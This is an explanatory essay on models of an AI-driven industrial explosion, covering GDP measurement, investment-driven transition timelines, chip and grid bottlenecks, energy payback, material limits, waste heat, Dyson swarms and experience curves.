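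| Sytsma, agents | AI can replace any worker; limited investment | 5.8% average growth to 2045 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI performs 4% of work by 2030; σ = 0.5 | 2.4% growth in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI performs 12% of work by 2030; σ = 0.5 | 5.4% growth in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI performs 30% of work by 2030; σ = 0.5 | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
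| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% growth by 2050 |

### Tonnes, kilowatt-hours and GDP

The forecasts in the table are for GDP, while Binder counts physical output. The two can differ greatly because GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it. A product that becomes nearly free counts for almost nothing in GDP, no matter how much of it factories make.

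Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care from other people, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5. The quantity of goods doubles every year, and the amount of care stays the same.

| Year | Goods, compared with the start | GDP, compared with the start | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.33 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.60 times | 20% |
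| 5 | 32 times | 1.94 times | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 2.00 times | 0.1% |

In the tenth year, factories double their output as they did in the first, but GDP barely grows because goods now make up only 0.1 percent of spending. If statisticians kept using prices from the start, they would report that GDP had grown about 500-fold. Statistical agencies in rich countries mostly update the prices they use every year, which gives a figure close to the one in the table. The example leaves out new factories, which count toward GDP as investment, so GDP would grow faster while an economy was building many of them.

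GDP can also miss income that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that American statistics leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, because other companies make its chips abroad. This has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

Binder accepts that human services will become expensive compared with goods. But a human task slows physical production only if mines, power stations, factories or building sites depend on it, and they don't depend on babysitters or singers. GDP is a better measure than physical production of how much richer people feel, because a family with a thousand times as many appliances may still be unable to afford a nurse.

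The two camps agree on more of the economics than their forecasts suggest. When machines take over every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends only on machines and growth explodes, much as Binder would expect. The camps disagree about whether and how soon this will happen. If a twentieth of the work stays human, output can rise less than threefold or several thousandfold, depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Nobody has measured that elasticity in an economy where machines do nearly everything else. Even if it were known, an economist tracking GDP and an engineer tracking kilowatt-hours could disagree about whether the same boom had ended.

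## The change from today's economy to an automated one

Even if AI learned to do every job tomorrow, the American economy could not start doubling every year. Growing at Binder's maximum rate would take far more machinery, metal and electricity than the economy now produces. Most of today's output is consumer goods and services, and facilities such as restaurants and hospitals cannot be converted to make steel.

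Binder expects the shortage to show up first in prices, as investors compete for the few machines and construction workers available. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to run factories that now stand idle.

### How much the first investment matters

Suppose investors build a group of factories that run without people. These factories reinvest everything they make and grow at a rate g. Meanwhile, the rest of the economy produces Y a year, does not grow, and gives the automated factories new equipment worth a share s of Y each year. If K is the value of the automated sector's buildings and equipment, K increases each year by

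gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the automated sector is worth this much after t years:

K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If it takes k dollars of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the sector produces as much as the old economy once K reaches kY. Total output has then doubled. Setting K equal to kY and solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gk / s) / g

The United States invests about 13 percent of GDP in buildings, equipment and housing, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit for s. With g = 0.6 and k = 3, investing all of that in the automated sector would double total output in about 4.5 years. Investing 0.1 percent of GDP, or roughly $30 billion a year, would take about 12.5 years to do the same.

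| Share of GDP invested | Years to double if g = 0.3 | Years to double if g = 0.6 | Years to double if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

The share matters so little because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output. Halving the outside investment makes the sector half as large at any given time, so it reaches any given size one doubling later, or about 1.2 years at g = 0.6. Cutting the share from 13 percent to 0.1 percent makes the sector 130 times smaller, which delays it by about seven doublings, or eight years.

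A few large companies could start the change to an automated economy without the rest of the country saving more. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025. This is more than 1 percent of American GDP, though they spent much of it on data centres rather than factories.

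### The change industry by industry

The simple model assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the automated sector wants to buy. Binder also built a more realistic model, which follows 71 American industries. Each industry can produce only as much as its existing equipment allows, and it needs other industries' products to expand. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new equipment it gets. Consumption stays at today's level, so living standards don't fall.

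Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Utilities, including electricity, grow more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Binder uses utilities as a measure of the whole economy because every industry needs energy.

| Output of utilities, compared with today | Free labour, current operating hours | Robots and computing at Binder's prices, current operating hours | Robots and computing at Binder's prices, around the clock |
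|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In the last column, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then, the economy has nearly the right mix of industries and is growing almost as fast as it can.

These figures assume that new equipment starts work immediately and that people consume no more than they do today. Binder then added construction lags and let consumption grow with the economy. The table shows the time to the first doubling if factories run around the clock.

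| Share of output invested | No lag | Average lag of six months | Average lag of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. With half of output invested and a six-month lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70 percent of output would not speed things up, because the industries that make machines and buildings could not expand fast enough to use the money.

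Reusing materials from existing buildings and equipment would not help much either. Binder let the planner demolish them for their materials, and this saved a few months at most, even when no material was lost. People still use most of these buildings and machines, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

The model makes these results optimistic by assuming a planner who knows from the first day that robots can run a factory, while real investors would want to see some factories succeed first. But companies may have built many robots and power stations before AI can do every job, and the model leaves out the head start this would give the economy.

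### Why the final goal makes little difference

Given a long enough period, the planner would begin in almost the same way whether its goal was to produce as much electricity as possible or as many shoes as possible.

Suppose a workshop can spend each year making either a copy of itself or 1,000 pairs of shoes. If it makes shoes from the start, its owner has 10,000 pairs after ten years. If the workshop and all its copies spend the first nine years copying themselves, there are 512 workshops, which make 512,000 pairs in the tenth year. If the workshops made chairs instead of shoes, an owner who wanted as many chairs as possible after ten years would also spend the first nine years making workshops.

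Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American name for a toll motorway. Going out of your way to join a motorway, then leaving it near your destination, saves time on a long journey but not on a short one. An owner who needs shoes within two years gains nothing by copying the workshop, since both plans produce 2,000 pairs. Investors who want a quick profit, or a government that wants higher living standards before the next election, might therefore choose a much slower path than Binder's planner.

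### Are advanced chips the real limit?

With only 71 industries, the model can't show whether advanced chips would run short.

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and it depends on specialized suppliers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that these machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2030. They might limit it to 200 gigawatts a year, measured by the power the chips use.

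So far, higher spending has raised chip prices more than it has increased supply. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the chip market is growing by only 11 percent a year after adjusting for price increases, and sales of chip-making equipment are growing slowly. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. But manufacturers may be holding back because they fear a crash, and TechInsights considers the present boom worse than the one that ended in 2000. If fear of a crash is holding them back, they could expand faster with guaranteed orders.

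Binder's remedy of starting chip plants early would be affordable because chips are a small part of the economy. If a plant took three years to build and the economy doubled every year, companies would have to prepare for eight times the current demand, so they would need about seven times as many plants under construction as in operation. If working chip plants made up 1 percent of the economy's equipment, the unfinished ones would tie up at most another 7 percent, which would slow growth but not stop it.

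Ordering extra chip plants three years ahead works better in an economy that has been growing quickly for years than in one that is just starting to. At the start, nobody will have placed those orders, so the makers of the first robots will have to share the existing supply of chips with all the other buyers.

How much Patel's limit matters depends on how much computing each automated worker needs. Binder calculates that one server could replace 130 workers, and such a server uses about 12 kilowatts. At 200 gigawatts a year, companies could add about 17 million of these servers, enough to replace some 2 billion workers, and the limit would hardly matter. If AI needed 100 times as much computing per worker, the same chips would replace only about 20 million workers a year, and the supply of chips could hold back the whole expansion. Binder accepts that growth could slow considerably if computing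 were a thousand times more expensive than he assumed, but he expects costs to fall quickly.

Some parts of a robot, such as the controls for its motors, can use older chips, which are easier to make in large numbers. A shortage of advanced chips could therefore leave the economy with plenty of machines but too little computing power to run them well.

Better data could settle much of this dispute. Economists could separate chip plants, printing machines and their main suppliers from the rest of the electronics industry and give each its own construction time. If ASML and its suppliers received large guaranteed orders, their response would show whether they can expand faster. Tests of AI in real factories would show how much computing each job takes.

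### Waiting for a grid connection

Data centres already show how a building boom can raise electricity demand faster than the grid can expand. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

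*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes an outlook that counts 93 large AI data centres with a total projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Eastmoney reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak. Morales identifies the grid as the bottleneck, not chips. Patel expects chips to become the tighter limit later, so they could both be right.

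Binder's transition would require a far larger expansion. American power stations generate more than 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so doubling their output would add about eight times the growth that the IEA expects in data centres' electricity use worldwide between 2025 and 2030. In Binder's model, one country would have to do this in four or five years. Robots working day and night could build power stations and lines much faster than today's crews, but they could not shorten the wait for permits.

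Some of the delay comes from how companies use and manage the grid. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a connection. Up to 1,600 gigawatts could connect soon if grid operators got more out of existing lines and regulators allowed more flexible connections. A capable AI could help plan such changes, but regulators would still have to approve them.

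Some American data centre developers want to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from natural gas. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building, according to the IEA. A data centre's power use varies a lot, so a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre demands. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. Generating power on site may therefore be no faster than waiting for the grid.

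A long wait for permits doesn't always reduce the long-run growth rate. If each permit takes two years, the first factories start two years late, but companies can apply early for later ones. A fixed limit on how many projects can connect to the grid each year is much more restrictive. If a grid operator can connect only 50 gigawatts of new capacity a year, the grid can't grow faster than that, however many power stations the robots build.

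Governments are also not preparing for growth on this scale. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could make world energy demand in 2035 1 to 4 percent higher than it would otherwise be. It expects most of the economic gain to come in services that use little energy. An industrial explosion would therefore begin with a power grid planned for much slower growth.

### Competition and restraint

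Governments and local communities could also refuse to let the factories expand. Communities already oppose data centres over electricity prices and the environment, and surveys show growing concern about jobs. Governments can act quickly. Binder notes that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

In an interview with Forethought, Binder says he expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one, because competition makes slow growth an unstable choice. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another state, which would collect the profits. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. The leader would also have a military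 advantage, since an automated economy could make weapons without a large workforce.

Countries sometimes give up a technology that their rivals keep. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building more. Germany could do this without falling far behind because it had other sources of electricity. A country that gave up a technology that doubled a rival's output every year would fall much further behind. But the early years of the transition are slow, so opponents would have time to pass restrictions before the gap became obvious.

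Countries could also agree to hold back, and the scenario *AI 2040* includes an international deal. Binder thinks such limits would be hard to keep. Even if the United States and China agreed, they would have to prevent every other country from developing or importing the technology, and the temptation to break the agreement would never go away.

Limits on physical growth would be easier to check than limits on software. Mines, steelworks and power stations are hard to hide, and the International Energy Agency already uses satellites to track the construction of AI data centres. Stopping a violation would be harder than detecting it, especially if the violator were a country with a large army.

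The expansion also needs willing investors. The IEA notes that data centres now cost too much for companies to fund on their own, so construction depends on what lenders and shareholders expect to earn. In the simple model, only a nearly complete loss of confidence would probably stop the expansion, since cutting investment from 13 to 1 percent of GDP delays the first doubling by about four years. Such a cut would do more damage if it also stopped companies from reinvesting what the automated factories earn.

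### Who would buy the output

While the economy is expanding, many of a factory's customers are other factories, which buy steel, machines and power. This partly answers one reader's objection that production can't grow much faster than people's demand for goods, since no one would buy a car every other day. But if people stay in control, investors will build these factories only if they expect someone to want the output eventually.

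Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which would take roughly a decade if the first doubling takes four or five years and each later one takes about two. People might then want larger houses or round-the-clock personal care.

Demand depends on what people can pay for as well as what they want. Most people who lack a wealthy American's living standard are poor, and robots could lower the wages of people who work for a living. They could buy enough to support the expansion only if they owned some of the machines or if governments shared the proceeds with them. Otherwise, the machines' owners or governments would have to do the spending.

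Another reader replied that growth doesn't require ordinary consumers, because rival states could build weapons without any natural limit and a ruler could pursue enormous religious or ideological projects. The first reader answered that these are special cases, not the normal continuation of today's economy. Binder's competition argument makes an arms race less of a special case, but it doesn't show that every large economy would join one.

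People could also decide that they have enough. When an ordinary economy becomes more productive, workers can choose shorter hours instead of higher output. In an automated economy, shorter hours wouldn't reduce production, but owners could stop adding machines. They would have to reinvest very little to prevent rapid growth. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods and services to people. Even if the investment share stayed at a fifth of output, utilities would first double in under six years, assuming no construction lags.

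### Possible and likely

Binder compares people who dismiss explosive growth to Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Physicists were the right people to judge whether a bomb could work, but they could not tell from the physics whether anyone would build one. Building it took a war and an enormous government programme.

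Grilo's objection to Binder's work depends on the same distinction between what is possible and what is likely. The transition model shows that the economy could change its mix of industries within several years, which weakens one reason for doubt but not the others.

A reader who accepts the model might, for example, give a 50 percent chance that AI learns to do all the necessary work within the next few decades. If it does, the reader might give a 70 percent chance that no single product, such as chips, prevents rapid growth, and then a 50 percent chance that governments and owners allow it. Multiplying these figures gives 17.5 percent, even though each step is at least 50 percent likely. Binder's competition argument mainly affects the last figure, because an industrial explosion could begin even if only one large country allowed it.

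## Limits set by energy, materials and heat

A growing economy needs more energy every year, and the equipment that supplies this energy takes energy to build. The energy payback time is how long an energy source has to run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

An energy source's payback time, the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it, limits how fast the energy supply can grow. If the payback time is T years and the supply grows at a rate g per year, building new supply takes a share g × T of all energy. With a payback time of one year, growth of 0.5 a year takes half the energy, and growth of 1.0 a year takes all of it, leaving none for factories, homes or computers. An economy that relies on such a source can't double in less than about eight months,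 even if nothing else limits its growth.

### Power stations today

Binder calculated payback times for a fully automated American economy. For a sector that doesn't produce energy, the payback time is how long its equipment takes to make enough of the sector's product to replace that equipment, including what its suppliers use. The last column describes an economy in which solar panels supply all the electricity and electricity replaces fossil fuels.

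| Sector | Payback with today's energy mix | Payback with solar power only |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

If all electricity comes from solar power, the payback time for electricity is about 1.6 years, which alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. The limit for the whole economy is lower, at 0.48 a year, because all the other equipment has to double too. At that rate output doubles every 17 months, not counting construction delays. Binder's headline doubling time of about a year already includes an allowance for replacing fossil fuels, but these results suggest the allowance is too small for an economy running entirely on today's solar panels.

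### A solar grid that pays back in ten days

Today's silicon panels take a year or more to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because they have to survive decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts 25 years is a poor use of material. Binder therefore designed a solar grid to use as little material as possible and last one year.

The solar panel is a plastic sheet that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The sheet contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 1.2 days.

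The rest of the grid takes more energy to build than the panels. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, and cables, converters and pylons account for nearly two-thirds of that time. With a 3,000-kilometre line it would take 28 days, so it would make sense to move factories close to the panels.

These figures leave out the energy needed to build the factories that make the grid. One of Binder's aluminium smelting cells, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy that has gone into its aluminium equals the energy that went into the cell. Over a normal working life that hardly matters. But if the economy doubles every two weeks, most smelting cells are nearly new and have made little aluminium so far. For the 1,000-kilometre grid with batteries, Binder's calculation comes down to

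g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1

Here g is the growth rate per day, 10.4 is the payback time without factories, and 154 × g is the extra time the factories add, which rises with g. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building the factories and making the parts raise the doubling time to 16 days. Binder tried four versions of the grid, near and far from users, with and without batteries. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month, even when every step in the supply chain had to wait up to 12 days for its materials.

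Nobody has built such a grid. Companies don't yet make double-layer perovskite cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year. The AI model Claude estimated each factory's weight and construction time, but the result doesn't depend much on the factories being light. If they were as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days.

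Other sectors might well hold growth back first. If energy were free and nothing else changed, Binder's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would become the limit. He doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but he thinks robots, vehicles and chips could, since they have longer supply chains. A power grid that could double in two weeks would do little to speed up growth if adding chip plants took a year.

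### The minimum energy for making materials

Better engineering can reduce the energy needed to make a material, but not below a thermodynamic minimum. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron. If a process needed less, someone could let the iron rust, collect the energy released, turn the rust back into iron, and repeat the cycle forever, gaining energy each time. Aluminium bonds more strongly to oxygen, so its minimum is higher, about 29 megajoules per kilogram.

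The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. These ratios have barely changed in decades, and even a superintelligent engineer could at most halve the energy used. Smelting a tonne of aluminium now takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours, or 54 megajoules per kilogram. Getting closer to the minimum also tends to require more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and a fast-growing economy would have to build that equipment too.

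Some materials have more room for improvement. Copper in ore is usually bound to sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the copper takes, so in principle the chemistry needs no outside energy. But miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Making titanium also takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum, but every attempt to replace the current process has failed.

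If making every material in Binder's grid took only the minimum energy, the payback time with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Thinner panels have already saved far more than that, because physical limits allow much larger savings from using less material than from making each kilogram with less energy.

### Ores and fuels

Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Even if mines produced ten times as much iron, each tonne would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and the main constraint on producing it is electricity for smelting.

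Copper is more of a problem. Mined ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. Binder estimates how poor the ore would become and how much more mining equipment each tonne of copper would need.

| Size of the economy, compared with today | Copper in the ore | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
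|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

In rock with less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out. Its atoms are spread through the rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But manufacturers can often use aluminium instead. An aluminium cable must be roughly a quarter thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30 percent larger, which is acceptable in most factories but could be awkward in a robot's hand.

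Robot motors may also need dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that helps powerful magnets work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so producers would have to mine 50 to 100 tonnes of the mixture for each tonne of dysprosium. Magnets without rare earths exist but are far weaker. Overall, Binder expects poorer ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

Binder's solar grid would need surprisingly little metal. A version supplying 18 terawatts, close to the world's present energy use, would contain 16 million tonnes of copper, less than mines now produce in a year. At about 100 terawatts, known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out, though seawater contains more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium. Binder counts only the material needed to build the grid once. Since the grid lasts only a year, robots would have to recycle nearly all of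 its material or mine the same amount again every year.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, roughly 500 billion barrels, went into building today's equipment and buildings. Quadrupling them would take three times that much oil, which is all 1,500 billion recoverable barrels, and leave none for transport. An economy that doubles every year would reach that point in two years.

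Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last for many more doublings, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An industrial explosion could start with fossil fuels but would soon have to switch to another source. Binder chose solar power because nuclear plants are large and slow to build, and a delay does more harm the faster an economy grows.

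### Waste heat

Even clean energy can warm the planet, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. So far the effect is tiny. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply at just over 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts. By comparison, the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to figures used in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026).

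One percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs is about 1,210 terawatts, which is 64 times present energy use, or six doublings. If that much energy came from nuclear fusion, for example, the heat would average 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. This is about the same as the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1750.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the resulting temperature. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming is

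288 × ((1 + f)^(1/4) − 1)

Here f is the waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. The table applies the formula to repeated doublings of today's energy use.

| Doublings | Energy use, compared with today | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 64 times | 1% | 0.7 °C |
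| 8 | 256 times | 4% | 2.8 °C |
| 9 | 512 times | 8% | 5.6 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 16% | 11 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large regions uninhabitable for people. If energy use doubled every year, the heat would go from barely noticeable to dangerous in about four years. The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour.

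Nachtrieb and Smith extend the calculation and find that growth of 15 percent a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. They take the 15 percent from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, which is still a small part of the total, so the date is not a reliable forecast. But the calculation shows that exponential growth uses up even a huge margin quickly. With one doubling a year, the same limit would be about 14 years away.

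Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels, which reflect nothing and turn all the light into electricity, would add 0.3 units of heat for every unit of energy used.

Real solar panels can add heat to the Earth by absorbing more sunlight than the ground they cover would have. Suppose that, of every 100 units of sunlight, a panel absorbs 95 and turns 25 into electricity, while the bare ground would have absorbed 70. All the absorbed light eventually becomes heat, including the part that first powers a factory. The panel therefore adds 25 units of heat for 25 units of electricity, the same as a fusion plant if we ignore the plant's waste heat. Over darker ground that absorbs 85 units, the panel would add only 10. Putting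 panels on dark ground and making them more efficient could therefore let electricity use double at least once more before reaching the same heat limit.

To supply 1,210 terawatts at 40 watts per square metre, they would also have to cover 30 million square kilometres, about a fifth of all land. Covering all land would supply only about 6,000 terawatts, slightly more than eight doublings from today.

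People could offset some of the heat by making the planet more reflective. The Earth would have to reflect 30.7 percent of sunlight instead of 30 percent to cancel 1,210 terawatts. After ten doublings it would have to reflect about 41 percent, which would leave much less light for crops and solar panels. One doubling a year could therefore continue on Earth for several years, but probably not for more than a decade unless the economy produced far more with each unit of energy.

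### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 44 doublings above humanity's present energy use, and almost all of it misses the Earth. Machines could collect this energy with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how fast a swarm could be built with material from Mercury. They wanted to show that an advanced civilization could easily spread to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of aliens.

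The process would work as follows.

1. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. They use the power to mine rock and metal, and electromagnetic launchers throw the material into space.
3. Factories turn it into collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun.
4. The collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where it lets the machines launch more material.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power on Mercury, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half of the material is suitable for collectors. They allow five years to turn material into working collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

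The paper gives no doubling time, but its figures imply one of about eight months. Power grows from about 3 gigawatts to roughly 10²⁴ watts in 31 years, which is 48 doublings.

The energy payback time is far shorter. A square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kilograms, and the launchers have to lift 7.8 kilograms to provide it, at nine megajoules per kilogram. Near Mercury, that square metre provides about 305 watts for lifting, which supplies the 71 megajoules in less than three days. Growth is much slower than this because the collectors take five years to make. Putting the payback time and the five-year delay into the earlier formula for construction lags, g = r × e^(−gL), again gives a doubling time of about eight months. With a one-year delay, the doubling time would fall to about ten weeks.

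The calculation leaves out how the incoming power would heat the machines on Mercury. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's whole output reached the planet and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and the rock and iron under the launchers melt at around 2,000.

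The need to keep Mercury's surface cool enough limits how fast the planet can be taken apart. Taking it apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If lifting the material produces as much waste heat as useful work, the job takes about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin and about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin. With Armstrong and Sandberg's less efficient launchers, it could take up to nine times as long.

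Thinner collectors would solve most of this problem. Half of Mercury, spread over the whole swarm, would make iron sheets half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than a mirror needs to be. Sheets 100 times thinner would need only about 1 percent of the planet and 1.7 percent of the energy, and would cut the 850 years to 14. Sandberg now prefers very light foil collectors, which would need material from only the largest asteroids. Mining many asteroids would also spread the heat over more places. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes another simple design, a swarm of mirrors with most of the complex equipment on Mars, on Earth or in Earth orbit, and estimates that construction would take about fifty years.

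All these schedules assume that the machines can copy themselves. The mines, refineries, launchers and collector factories would have to double every eight months along with the power supply, using only what Mercury or the asteroids provide. Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation and cite NASA's design for a lunar factory as an early example, but its one-year copying time was also an assumption. Sandberg has said that the hardest part to model is how many of each machine to build at each stage. Binder's input-output tables solve this problem for an economy on Earth.

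A swarm would also do little to raise the limit on energy use on Earth. Power beamed down from space adds heat just as fusion does, so factories using the swarm's power would have to move off the planet too.

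## Faster machines: learning by doing, small scale and molecular manufacturing

Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year, assuming that nobody invents a better machine. The doubling time could be shorter if manufacturers learned to make the same robots more cheaply, or if engineers switched to much smaller machines that copy themselves faster.

### Experience curves

An experience curve describes how a product's unit cost falls as cumulative production, the total number ever made, grows. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by roughly the same percentage. If the cost halves after k doublings, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−1/k). With k = 3, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21 percent.

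Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought use such curves to estimate how quickly an industrial explosion would speed up. If robots take half as much work and equipment to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
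| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The only estimate they cite for robots themselves is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the raw data.

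The last three rows come from Bloom and colleagues, who compared progress with research effort rather than production. These rows apply to robots only if research grows at the same rate as the number of robots.

It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from practice. When an industry's output grows steadily for decades, costs that fall with experience look the same as costs that fall with time. If some of the saving came from years of research and testing, a factory that doubled its output every month would see costs fall less with each doubling than they did in the past.

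The biggest problem is that past savings came partly from replacing workers with machines, which does little for growth once robots make labour cheap. Robots would instead have to take less steel, machinery and energy to build, and the usual experience curves don't measure those savings separately.

### Endless doublings in six years

Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

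| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Robots, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 times |

Infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 years, because the total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years. The limit would be 2 years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and 10 years if it doubled after every five. Something must stop the process before it reaches the limit.

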